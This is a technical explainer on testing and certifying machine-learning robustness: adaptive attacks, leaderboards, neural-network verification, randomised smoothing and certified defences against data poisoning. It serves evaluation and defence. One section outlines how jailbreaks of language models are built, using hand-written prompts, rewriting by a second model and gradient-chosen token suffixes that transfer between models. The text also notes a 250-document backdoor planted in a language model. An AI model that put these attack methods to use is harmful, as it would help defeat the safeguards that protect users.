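| Black-box attacks beat white-box attacks | A white-box attacker can use any black-box method and more |
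| Random search finds errors that gradients miss | Random changes are usually a far weaker search |
| A much larger budget doesn't lower accuracy | It permits everything the smaller budget did, and much more |
| An unlimited budget leaves some accuracy | The attacker could replace the image with one of another class |

If the hypothetical classifier kept 40% accuracy at a budget of 255 levels, the tester would know that her attack was broken, even if she knew nothing about the defence.

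A test can pass all five checks and still be wrong. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic, Paudel and colleagues studied defences that add random noise inside the network. They concluded that researchers had begun to treat these signs as a sufficient test, although the signs miss some cases of masking. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives a longer checklist of common mistakes and warns that its items are neither necessary nor sufficient.

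*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarking of Machine Learning Models for Real-World Deployments* (Pintor, 2025) lists six indicators of failure that can be found by inspecting the attack, with a remedy for each, such as changing the loss or the step size. One of them, "silent success", occurs when the search passes through a misclassified image but returns a later one that the model classifies correctly. In one of Pintor's examples, repairing a faulty test lowered the measured robust accuracy from 94% to 0%.

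Testers can also check the attack on errors they know exist. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes planting adversarial examples in a defended model and checking whether the attack finds them. If the attack misses them, its failure on other images is weak evidence that the model is robust. If it finds them, the evidence is stronger but still incomplete, because the real errors may be harder to find than the planted ones.

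### Defences that failed when others tested them

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences accepted at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without a proof, and found that seven relied on obfuscated gradients. They defeated six of the seven completely and one partially while keeping to the threat model in each paper, leaving the six with between 0% and 9% accuracy and the seventh with 55%. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training, one of the two defences that did not rely on obfuscated gradients, kept 47% accuracy.

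Many researchers then began to include adaptive attacks in their papers. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Florian Tramèr and colleagues checked how well those researchers had tested their defences, and broke many of the defences with new attacks. They looked in each paper for reasons the defence might still be weak, then based an attack on them. They reported results for every defence they had initially selected, including any that survived. They drew conclusions only about the original tests, and allowed that some of the techniques could still improve robustness.

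Croce, Gowal and colleagues also examined nine defences that adjust the image or the model for each input, and found that all nine papers had overstated robust accuracy. One result fell from 51.0% to 3.7%, and another from 69.7% to 33.7%. Four of the defences made an already robust model weaker. The nine took 2 to 518 times as long to classify an image as the models they were built on.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) also found very little robustness in a newer defence that had seemed promising partly because people could interpret its gradients. It warns that adaptive attacks can contain bugs. These can make a defence look better by weakening the attack, or worse by letting it change images more than allowed. The tester should therefore save the altered images and use separate code to check their labels and the size of each change.

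### The current leaders

RobustBench is a public leaderboard that scores robust image classifiers with AutoAttack. Its "best known" column replaces AutoAttack's result when someone finds a stronger attack. For CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, its leaders in April 2026 were:

| Model | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy | Best known robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 73.71% |
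| The same network with MeanSparse added | 93.60% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 93.11% | 71.59% | 71.59% |

MeanSparse, a step added after training, would have ranked first if scored with AutoAttack alone, but an attack adapted to it lowered its score by more than two points. A transfer attack lowered the score of a defence further down the list from 71.28% to 64.20%.

Mądry and colleagues' network scores 44.04% on the same test, so robust accuracy has risen by almost 30 points since 2017. The leading network used 300 million artificial images in training but still misclassifies more than a quarter of the test images under changes of about 3% of the brightness range. A network with ordinary training has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0% robust accuracy. On CIFAR-100, which has ten times as many classes, the leading network on RobustBench has 75.22% clean accuracy and 42.66% robust accuracy.

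Progress at the top of RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list seems to have slowed. *VanillaBench* (2026) counted 98 robust models on the list, and the newest were from 2024. But the list may miss progress on other kinds of model. RobustBench excludes randomised models, models with zero gradients and models that run an optimisation for each input, because the standard attacks can't test them reliably.

### Language models

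An attacker can send a language model any prompt, so limiting how far the prompt moves from an original would make little sense. The tester instead lists outcomes the model should never produce, such as working instructions for a weapon. Each outcome takes the place of a test image and counts as a failure if any permitted prompt produces it. The budget is usually a number of prompts, a number of conversation turns or an amount of computing time.

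Some attackers write jailbreaks by hand, while others have a second language model rewrite each failed prompt after seeing the response. A white-box attacker can add a string of tokens to a harmful request and use gradients to choose which tokens to replace. Tokens are discrete, so the attacker can use gradients only to shortlist replacements and must then test them. Strings that work on one model sometimes work on others, which allows transfer attacks.

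#### Judging success

A tester also has to decide what counts as a successful attack. Searching the response for phrases such as "I can't help" takes little compute, but it wrongly counts useless answers, invented answers and differently worded refusals as successful attacks. Many testers use a grading model that compares the response with written criteria. For an agent that can take actions, a program can sometimes check the outcome directly, for instance by testing whether the agent sent a private file to the attacker.

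Grading errors matter most when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose 5% of responses are harmful, and the grader flags 90% of these but also 3% of the harmless ones. It will flag 0.9 × 5% + 0.03 × 95%, or about 7.4%, of all responses, and nearly two-fifths of those flags will be false alarms. The tester should have people check a sample of both the flagged and the unflagged responses, as when estimating label noise.

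#### Counting attempts

As with replayed jailbreaks, an attack that fails once may work on the next attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 5%, this is 40% after ten attempts and 99.4% after 100. The formula fails if some forbidden outcomes are easier to produce than others. A model that always produces 5% of the forbidden outcomes and never produces the rest also averages 5% per attempt, but its success rate is still 5% after 100 attempts. The tester should therefore run the repeated attempts and report the success rate for several values of k.

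The grader's mistakes also accumulate over repeated attempts. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, then after 100 attempts at each outcome it will have flagged about 63% of the outcomes, even for a perfectly safe model. Someone needs to confirm at least one success for each outcome before the tester counts that outcome.

The right number of attempts depends on the threat model. Ten may be enough if the provider closes an account after a few suspicious requests, but an attacker with many accounts could make thousands. In 2025, researchers showed that adaptive attacks also defeat published defences for language models.

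### Are small changes a realistic threat?

Critics of norm-limited tests argue that real attackers have no reason to keep every pixel within 3% of its original brightness. They can crop or blur a picture, as the people behind the phishing pages did, or choose a different one. Few attackers know the model's parameters. Robust accuracy at 8/255 might therefore measure resistance to an attack that nobody carries out.

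A model's error under small pixel changes is a lower bound on the error an attacker could cause if he can make both those changes and larger ones. A model that fails this test is therefore worrying, but passing gives no reason to trust a model, because resistance to small changes may not extend to crops or stickers. Athalye and colleagues note that training only on ℓ∞ attacks gives limited protection even against changes measured by other norms. The bound also doesn't apply to someone who puts a sticker on a road sign, since he can't set the brightness of each pixel in the camera's picture.

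Goodfellow and colleagues offer a different justification. A digital image often stores only 256 brightness levels, so it discards differences smaller than one level. A classifier that changes its answer because of such differences has learned something wrong, whether or not an attacker exploits it. This argument is convincing for changes of less than one level. For changes of 8 levels, the argument depends on the weaker claim that people would still see the same object.

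Norms also set a precise limit on attacks, so researchers can test different defences against the same attacker and tell when an attack exceeds that limit. This made it easy to show that many defences failed. Mądry and colleagues accept that norms only partly capture visual similarity, and call for better measures.

These are good enough reasons to keep the small-norm tests for comparing training methods. But a developer deciding whether to release a product needs a test built on her own threat model. For a malware detector, that means testing on altered programs that still run. Pintor recommends testing attacks that someone could carry out, under realistic conditions. She describes a 2025 competition for Android malware detectors that covered both modified programs and changes in malware over time. Changes over time matter because a detector that resists adversarial examples can still perform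 worse as new kinds of malware appear.

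## Proving limits on what an attacker can do

The attacks on the invented classifier left it with 51% accuracy, so its error under the worst permitted changes is at least 49%. Goodfellow and Papernot explain in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning* that testing gives a lower bound on a system's failure rate, because it finds only some of the inputs that make the system fail. A security guarantee needs an upper bound, which requires proving that no untried input causes a failure.

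Goodfellow and Papernot use the term "verification" for proving such limits. For normal inputs, the nearest equivalent is statistical learning theory, whose bounds are usually too loose to use. For adversarial inputs, researchers can sometimes prove much more about a particular image.

### Closing in from both sides

A verifier is a program that tries to prove that no permitted change to an image alters the model's answer. If it succeeds, the proof is called a certificate for that image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the model classifies correctly and the verifier certifies.

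Suppose a verifier certifies 38% of the invented test images at a budget of 8 brightness levels:

| Result | Test images |
|---|---|
| The model is wrong, or an attack succeeded | 4,900 |
| The model is right and the verifier certified the image | 3,800 |
| No attack succeeded, but the verifier found no proof | 1,300 |

The worst-case error on this test set is therefore between 49% and 62%. A better attack would move some of the 1,300 undecided images into the first row, and a better verifier would move some into the second. For new images from the same population, sampling error widens the range by about one percentage point at each end.

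She should also check whether any image has both a certificate and a successful attack. That would mean the verifier has a bug, the attack exceeded the budget, or the two programs tested slightly different models.

### Passing intervals through a network

Interval bound propagation is the simplest method of verification. It replaces each brightness value with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of every later number in the network.

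A tiny network with two inputs shows how this works. It calculates

a = x₁ + x₂, b = x₁ − x₂, score = ReLU(a) − ReLU(b) − 0.75,

and answers "dog" if the score is positive and "wolf" otherwise. ReLU, a common building block of neural networks, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. If both inputs are 0.5, the score is 1 − 0 − 0.75 = 0.25, so the answer is "dog". The attacker may change each input by up to the budget:

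| Quantity | Range at a budget of 0.05 | Range at a budget of 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ and x₂ | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| a | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| b | −0.1 to 0.1 | −0.2 to 0.2 |
| ReLU(a) | 0.9 to 1.1 | 0.8 to 1.2 |
| ReLU(b) | 0 to 0.1 | 0 to 0.2 |
| Score | 0.05 to 0.35 | −0.15 to 0.45 |

At a budget of 0.05, the score is always positive, which proves that the answer stays "dog". At 0.1, the range includes negative scores, so the verifier can't prove this, even though it is still true. The lowest score in the table, −0.15, combines the smallest a with the largest b. These can't occur together, because the smallest a requires both inputs to be 0.4 and the largest b requires x₁ to be 0.6. Interval bounds don't account for such connections, so they can be too wide but never too narrow.

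With ten classes, the verifier calculates a lower bound on the difference between the correct class's score and each of the other nine scores. If all nine bounds are positive, the verifier certifies the image. The calculation takes only about twice as long as classifying the image, but the ranges tend to widen at every layer and may become useless in a deep network.

Developers can train a network to keep its interval bounds narrow. In *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018) found that these bounds can be quite weak for general networks, but that a network trained with a suitable loss and schedule adapts so that the bounds become tight. A weak certificate can therefore mean that the developers didn't train the network for verification, rather than that it is easy to attack.

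### Splitting the problem into cases

A verifier can do better by keeping track of how the numbers depend on the inputs. In the tiny network at a budget of 0.1, b lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and over that range ReLU(b) never exceeds the straight line 0.5b + 0.1. Substituting the line into the score gives

score ≥ 0.5x₁ + 1.5x₂ − 0.85,

which is at least −0.05 when both inputs are at least 0.4. This is closer to the truth than −0.15 but still doesn't settle the question.

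Branch and bound settles it by considering two cases:

- If b is negative or zero, ReLU(b) is 0. The score is x₁ + x₂ − 0.75, which is at least 0.05.
- If b is positive, ReLU(b) is x₁ − x₂. The score is 2x₂ − 0.75, which is also at least 0.05.

The score is positive in both cases, so the answer can't change. If a case were still undecided in a larger network, the verifier would split it again on another ReLU.

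Only unstable ReLUs, whose input could be either positive or negative, need splitting, but each one can double the number of cases. With 50 unstable ReLUs there are up to 2⁵⁰ cases, which would take about 36 years to check at a million per second. Larger networks have more ReLUs, and a larger budget makes more of them unstable. In practice, the verifier usually checks far fewer cases than the maximum because it drops a case as soon as its bound is positive.

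*Beta-CROWN* (2021) includes the splits in fast calculations of linear bounds like the one above. The method is sound, meaning it never certifies an image that has a successful attack, and complete, meaning it decides every image if given enough time. The user can also stop it early and keep the best bound found so far.

### The 2026 verification competition

Researchers compare verifiers in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. Each task consists of a network, a property and a time limit, and a tool has to prove the property or find a counterexample. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report the results for 13 tools in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The organisers ran the tools on cloud machines of equal cost. Tools earned 10 points for a correct answer and lost 150 for a wrong one. The main track had 3,373 tasks in 24 groups, and scores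 were scaled so that the maximum for each group was 100.

| Tool | Score | Properties proved | Counterexamples found |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 1,639 | 998 |

α,β-CROWN, which builds on Beta-CROWN, solved 3,164 tasks, or 94%. It had also won the previous year, ahead of NeuralSAT and PyRAT, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. Vibecheck is new. Its developers created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

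Many of the tasks behind the 94% involve small networks, such as an aircraft collision-avoidance system with 300 neurons and five inputs, so the figure doesn't show that verifiers can handle 94% of the networks in use. The largest network was VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters, and α,β-CROWN proved all 18 of its properties. Some of these properties allowed changes to only one pixel, though others allowed changes to every pixel.

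A network's parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. On two vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of 200 properties when an attacker could change each pixel by at most one brightness level. The researchers who proposed these tasks had already removed the images that a simpler verifier could certify easily. On traffic-sign recognition networks, whose internal values are mostly limited to 1 and −1, α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples in 45 tasks, but no tool proved any property.

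#### What certification costs

One group of tasks came from six networks that Konstantin Kaulen had trained to be easy to certify. He ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. The results for the four CIFAR-10 networks were:

| Budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Standard | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
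| 2/255 | Wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| 8/255 | Standard | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| 8/255 | Wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |

At the smaller budget, the standard network has the higher certified accuracy, but the wide network may be more robust. If every undecided image turned out to be safe, the wide network would reach 74.6% and the standard one 72.6%. Across all six networks, 2,994 images remained undecided. Running them one after another would have taken about 35 days.

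At 8/255, the standard network's robust accuracy on these images is known to be between 35.5% and 36.8%. RobustBench's leading network has 93.7% clean accuracy, but its robust accuracy is only known to be at most 73.7%. So a developer who wants a proven minimum currently has to accept much lower clean accuracy.

#### Verifiers also have bugs

A proof can be wrong if the program that produced it has a bug. Eight of the 13 tools lost points for false proofs or for missing or invalid counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94 such penalties and α,β-CROWN had one. Agate, a new tool, had 955, partly because of a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

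The organisers usually don't know the right answer, so they accept a proof unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT claimed proofs for all 200 vision-transformer properties and received full marks. It may have a better method for these networks, but the task proposers had also removed most of the images on which a strong attack could succeed, and they warn that the remaining tasks may not expose false proofs. ACT received ten penalties on other tasks. To catch false proofs, one group of tasks contains counterexamples that its designers hid where ordinary attacks are unlikely to find them. α,β-CROWN's only penalty came from this group.

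Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but the computer running the network rounds its results. Very close to a boundary between classes, the computed answer can differ from the exact one, so a tester should be wary of certificates with tiny margins.

### Certifying a vote under random noise

Randomised smoothing gives certificates without analysing the inside of a network, which makes it practical for larger models. It adds random Gaussian noise to every brightness value of an image, asks the model to classify the noisy copy, and repeats this thousands of times. The class with the most votes is the final answer. *Certified PEFTSmoothing* (2024) writes this new, smoothed classifier G in terms of the original model F as

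G(x) = the class c with the largest P( F(x + δ) = c ), with δ drawn from N(0, σ²I).

σ is the standard deviation of the noise in each brightness value. If the winning class has probability p of receiving each vote, its certified radius is

R = σΦ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the point below which a share p of the standard normal distribution lies. No change with an ℓ2 size below R can alter G's answer. For σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28 and the radius is 0.64. If p is one half or less, this formula gives no certificate.

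The formula comes from the worst case, in which a flat boundary separates the images that F calls "dog" from all the others. If 90% of the noisy copies fall on the dog side, the boundary is 1.28 standard deviations from the original image, a distance of 0.64. As the attacker moves the image straight towards the boundary, the vote for "dog" falls to 81% after a distance of 0.2, 68% after 0.4 and 50% after 0.64. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that the guarantee is tight, meaning that no larger radius would be safe for every model with the same vote.

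#### Estimating the vote

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the tester estimates it by sampling. Suppose 9,100 of 10,000 noisy copies receive the label "dog". Using the observed share of 0.91 would give a radius of 0.67, but the true p could be lower. She therefore uses a one-sided lower confidence limit, which is just over 0.90 at 99.9% confidence, and certifies a radius of 0.64.

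The certificate then has at most a 0.1% chance of being wrong because of an unlucky sample. If she certifies 10,000 images this way, she should allow for up to about ten wrong certificates. Taking more samples increases the radius she can certify, but slowly. Even if all 10,000 copies of an image got the same label, she could certify a radius of at most 1.6, and with 100,000 copies that limit would rise to about 1.9.

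#### Limits of smoothing

The certificate applies to the smoothed classifier G. If the developers certify G but release the original model F because it runs faster, their customers get no guarantee. The released product also has to add noise and take a vote, and it may need to decline to answer when the vote is close.

F also has to recognise objects through heavy noise, which ordinary training doesn't prepare it for. It can be trained from scratch on noisy images, but *Certified PEFTSmoothing* fine-tunes an existing model instead. A larger σ adds more noise, which increases the radius for a given vote but makes the vote less decisive. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 reduced p from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius would fall from 0.64 to 0.52. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) cites several negative results that point to an unavoidable trade-off between accuracy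 and robustness in smoothed models.

Cohen and colleagues certified 49% accuracy on ImageNet for ℓ2 changes smaller than 0.5. In 2019, smoothing was the only certified defence shown to be feasible on ImageNet. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, changes each value by about a third of a brightness level. On a CIFAR-10 picture, the radius of 0.64 covers changes of just under 3 levels to every value, so it can't certify the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels.

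### Certificates against poisoned data

Voting can also protect against poisoned training data. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into subsets that don't overlap, trains a separate classifier on each one, and combines their predictions by vote. An attacker who adds or removes one training example affects only one subset, and therefore at most one vote.

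Suppose the invented classifier's developers divide their 50,000 images into 100 subsets of 500 and train a classifier on each. On one test image, 70 of the classifiers vote "dog" and 30 vote "wolf". Each vote that the attacker switches reduces the lead by two, so he needs to switch 20 to reach a 50–50 tie. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) describes a rule that breaks ties in favor of the class that comes first in the list. Under this rule, the prediction can withstand 20 additions or removals if "dog" comes before "wolf", and 19 otherwise.

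Altering one image can change two votes, because the method assigns each example to a subset using a number computed from its contents. The altered image may move to a different subset, which amounts to removing an example from one subset and adding an example to another. The 70–30 vote then withstands only about ten altered images. If the attacker can change only the labels and the assignment ignores them, each change can affect only one vote, and the limit is again about 20.

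Training also has to be deterministic, with fixed random seeds, so that an untouched subset always produces the same classifier. Otherwise votes could change for reasons unrelated to the poison.

The certificate covers every kind of poisoning within its budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the certificate also covers backdoors, assuming the trigger wouldn't fool classifiers trained on clean data. A large sticker that hides the dog could violate that assumption.

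#### How many examples the guarantee covers

Levine and Feizi certified at least half of the MNIST test images against more than 500 images added to the training set. On CIFAR-10, they certified at least half against only nine added images, or 0.018% of the training set. The CIFAR-10 limit is lower partly because each classifier learns from very little data, which matters more for photographs than for digits.

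The invented backdoor attack alters 250 training images, which is too many for 100 subsets, because even a unanimous vote can't withstand more than 50 switched votes. To withstand 250 altered images, each affecting two votes, the developers would need about 1,000 subsets of only 50 images each. Few of the classifiers would be accurate, so their votes would rarely be decisive enough for a certificate.

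*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) improves the guarantee by using each example in several classifiers whose training sets partly overlap. But there may be little room for further improvement. According to the lethal dose conjecture, the largest number of poisoned examples any method can withstand is roughly the size of the training set divided by the number of examples needed to learn the task. If this is true, both voting methods are within a constant factor of the limit, provided they use the most data-efficient learner available.

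#### Newer methods

Voting requires developers to replace one model with many, so some researchers certify an ordinary training run instead. *Abstract Gradient Training* (2025) presents a single framework for certifying against poisoning, for unlearning (removing the influence of chosen training examples) and for differential privacy (limiting how much any one example can affect the result). It tracks the range of parameters that training could reach, much as interval bound propagation tracks the range of a score. It distinguishes attackers who can change existing examples only slightly from those who can insert any examples they choose.

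*Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming* (2026) claims the first general framework for sound and complete certification of standard, unmodified training. It expresses certification as an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers. The problem must represent the training process as well as the finished model, so it grows with the number of examples, parameters and training steps.

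Gupta, Prabhu and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness of Linear Classifiers to Targeted Data Poisoning*, consider an attacker who changes only training labels to alter one prediction. They prove that finding how many label changes the model can withstand is NP-complete even for linear classifiers, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently in every case. Their method instead calculates lower and upper bounds on that number. *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026) deals specifically with backdoors, using f-divergences, which measure the difference between two probability distributions.

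Stronger guarantees still take more resources to obtain. An attack used 250 documents to plant a backdoor in a language model with 13 billion parameters. That is far more than the nine insertions certified on CIFAR-10, and the language model is much larger than the models certified there.

### When an estimate looks like a guarantee

The CLEVER score, which IBM researchers presented in 2018, estimates the smallest change to an input that could alter a model's answer. It starts with the margin between the model's two highest class scores. If the margin is 6 and can shrink by at most 4 for each unit of change to the image, an attacker must change the image by at least 6/4 = 1.5 units to alter the answer.

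This reasoning is valid if 4 is the steepest slope anywhere near the image. CLEVER estimates the steepest slope by measuring the gradient at many random points, recording the largest value in each batch, and applying extreme value theory, the statistics of rare maxima, to those values. But if the samples miss a narrow region where the slope is 12, the reasoning guarantees only 0.5 units.

Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, objected that "an estimate of a bound is not a bound". Gradient masking interferes with CLEVER as well as with attacks. If the model rounds brightness values first, nearly every sampled gradient is zero, and CLEVER's estimate of the change an attacker needs is enormous even when a small one would be enough.

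*On Extensions of CLEVER* (2018) replies that CLEVER uses the model's raw class scores, which avoids one common cause of vanishing gradients, and samples so many points that it is likely to escape a region where gradients are masked. It accepts that steps such as rounding need separate treatment. The reply makes CLEVER more credible as an estimate, but CLEVER still doesn't prove a limit on attacks, because an attacker could succeed using a single region that the sampling missed.

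Randomised smoothing also relies on random samples, but it gives a real guarantee. It uses the samples to estimate the share of votes for one class, and the confidence limit for a share is valid for any model. CLEVER uses its samples to estimate a maximum slope, and a finite sample can miss an arbitrarily steep slope in a small enough region. CLEVER can be useful for comparing similar models, but its score shouldn't go in the same column as a certified radius.

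### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the changes it was proved for. An ℓ∞ certificate for 8 brightness levels doesn't cover a small yellow sticker, which changes a few pixels by much more, or any other backdoor trigger that exceeds that limit. A poisoning certificate doesn't protect against an attacker who alters only test images.

Researchers have extended certificates to more realistic changes. *Learning perturbation sets for robust machine learning* (2020) applies randomised smoothing to the inputs of a generator, a model that produces altered versions of an image. The certificate covers a range of the generator's outputs, but not real changes that the generator can't produce. Two groups of tasks in the 2026 competition have similar limits. One covers camera movements, but the examples given are shifts of a hundredth of a millimetre and turns of 0.00025 degrees.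 The other covers rewordings of sentences by drawing a box around their numerical representations, so a rewording that falls outside the box has no certificate.

The choice of images is another limit. Goodfellow and Papernot point out that nobody can list every natural input around which a classifier should give a constant answer. They add that researchers choose small neighbourhoods because people agree that everything inside them belongs to one class, but the region that should get the same answer is probably larger and less regular. A product could run a verifier on each new picture, but this takes time and would show only that the answer is stable.

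A certified prediction can still be wrong. A model that answers "dog" to every image would get a certificate for every prediction at any budget, but its accuracy on the invented test set would be 10%. Certified accuracy accounts for this by counting only correctly classified images, but a user who sees a certificate for a new prediction has no label to check it against. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses certificates to measure the strength of attacks. It takes an adversarial image that a smoothed classifier gets wrong and certifies a radius within which every image gets the same wrong answer.

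## Running the four tests together and reading the results

Each of the four tests changes one condition and leaves the others normal. For example, the noise test evaluates models on normal inputs, and the adversarial test attacks a model trained on the developers' usual data. A deployed model may have been trained on bad labels and also receive adversarial inputs, so the tester has to decide which combinations to try.

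### Nine conditions

Training data can be clean, noisy or poisoned. Test inputs can be normal, shifted (drawn from a different population) or adversarial. Crossing them gives nine conditions:

| Training data | Normal inputs | Shifted inputs | Adversarial inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Generalisation error | Error on a new population | Adversarial error |
| Noisy | Damage from labelling mistakes | Whether the mistakes do more damage on a new population | Whether the mistakes make attacks easier |
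| Poisoned | Overall damage from the poison | Whether the poison still works in new conditions | Backdoors |

The original four tests cover the first column and the top-right cell. All four can miss the backdoor in the invented classifier. The poisoned model gets 94.9% of normal inputs right, a drop of only 0.1 points. The adversarial test usually attacks a model trained on clean data, which has no backdoor. Even on the poisoned model, a search that can change each brightness value by at most 8 levels can't add the trigger, a yellow square. The tester finds the backdoor only when she gives the poisoned model images with the trigger, and it labels 97% of them as dogs.

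The middle column also matters for backdoors. A trigger that works in a digital file may fail when somebody prints it, sticks it on a wall and photographs it in poor light. An attacker who can only influence the model through its camera needs the trigger to work under those conditions.

### Choosing which conditions to run

Which tests to run depends on who can write to the training data, who can submit inputs and how much harm a failure would do. Suppose a company's own staff label the pictures for an app that sorts holiday photographs. Nobody gains much by fooling the app, and a misfiled photograph does little harm. The company needs to test the model on normal inputs, once after training on clean data and once after training on noisy data, and also to test it on pictures from new phones.

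A malware detector that learns from files its users send in needs far more testing. People who write malware can add to its training data and choose its inputs, and one missed file may let them into a network. Its developers should run all nine conditions, starting with the bottom-right one. A camera that sorts bottles inside a factory needs an amount of testing somewhere in between. Outsiders can't submit inputs, so adversarial tests can wait, but the lens can get dirty, so testing the shifted condition is essential. If an outside firm labels the training images, the developers should also test for poisoning.

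Harold Booth of NIST similarly told a government advisory board that users should understand how the many available metrics relate to their own deployments, according to Nextgov's *NIST promotes testbed to address threats targeting ML systems* (2022).

### What a plan costs

Suppose the invented classifier's developers choose four noise rates (0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of labels replaced) and three poison budgets (125, 250 and 500 images), with five seeds for each. This takes (4 + 3) × 5 = 35 training runs. The five models at 0% noise are also the controls for the poisoned ones. Training on every combination of noise rate and poison budget, including no poison, would take 4 × 4 × 5 = 80 runs.

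The time per run depends on how the developers train the model. *Certified Robust Neural Networks* (Bennouna, Lucas and Van Parys, 2023) reports training times for a ResNet-18 network on CIFAR-10. One pass through the training data took 0.24 minutes with ordinary training and 2.60 minutes with adversarial training. At 200 passes per model, 35 runs on the same hardware would take 28 hours with ordinary training and nearly 13 days with adversarial training.

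Testing a trained model on another kind of input needs no more training, so the tester can fill a whole row of the grid using the same models. Strong attacks are still slow, so she could attack all 35 models on 1,000 images each and use the full 10,000 only for the model the developers want to release. With 1,000 images, an accuracy near 50% has an interval of about three percentage points either side.

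The plan has three gaps. It trains one model on each corrupted copy of the data, whereas the fuller noise experiment trained three, so it can't separate the effect of the corruption from the effect of the seed. It also leaves out targeted poisoning, which needs a new poisoned training set for each photograph and could take 100 runs at a single budget. Five seeds also give little information about an attack that either works or fails. If a backdoor fails in all five runs, the 95% upper limit on its chance of working in another run is still 45%.

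### When the model is too large to retrain

The developers of a large language model can't train it 35 times. They have three substitutes, and each leaves something out.

Developers can run the whole plan on several small models and extend the trend to the large one, but the trend may not continue. Deeper networks diverged more often on noisy text. In the poisoning studies, larger models retained one backdoor better than smaller ones through later training, but retained a mild preference less well. Developers should treat any figure obtained this way for the large model as an extrapolation and state which sizes they tested.

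Fine-tuning takes much less compute than pretraining, so the developers may be able to repeat it with noisy or poisoned examples. The poisoned runs cover attacks by people who can write to the fine-tuning data, such as labelling contractors, but not attacks by people who plant web pages in the pretraining text.

**Data audits.** Reviewers can read a random sample of the training data instead. If 250 of the invented classifier's 50,000 images are poisoned, a sample of 500 has a 92% chance of including at least one, but the reviewer still has to notice the yellow square. Large text collections are much harder to audit this way. A model with 13 billion parameters might train on 260 billion tokens, or 260 million documents if they average 1,000 tokens each. A sample of 10,000 documents would have about a 1% chance of including any of 250 poisoned ones. An audit also can't measure what the bad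 examples do to the model.

### Clean accuracy against robust accuracy

Changes that improve results in one column of the grid can affect results in another. Adversarial training, the best-known example, usually makes a model less accurate on normal inputs. *VanillaBench* compares robust models with ordinarily trained ones of the same or a similar design, and finds that the robust models are still substantially less accurate on normal inputs. This is better evidence than a comparison between unrelated networks, where the design could explain the difference.

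Researchers disagree about whether the loss is inherent. *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training* (2026) cites two arguments that it can be inherent. Tsipras and colleagues showed that accuracy and robustness conflict for certain data distributions, and Ilyas and colleagues blamed features that help predict the class but that small changes to the input can reverse.

An invented example shows how such a conflict can arise. Suppose every picture of a dog or a wolf has one clear feature, which points to the right animal 90% of the time, and 100 faint ones. Each faint feature averages 0.3 for dogs and −0.3 for wolves, and varies independently with a standard deviation of 1. A model that averages the faint features gets 99.9% of pictures right. But an attacker who can shift each feature by 0.6 can make a dog's faint features look exactly like a wolf's, and the model then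 gets only 0.1% right. A model that uses only the clear feature gets 90% right with or without the attack, as long as a shift of 0.6 is too small to reverse that feature.

No training method can avoid this. To reach 99% clean accuracy, a model has to be right on at least 90% of the pictures whose clear feature is misleading, so it must rely on the faint features over the clear one. An attacked dog picture looks just like one of those misleading wolf pictures, so a model with 99% clean accuracy can get at most 9% of attacked pictures right.

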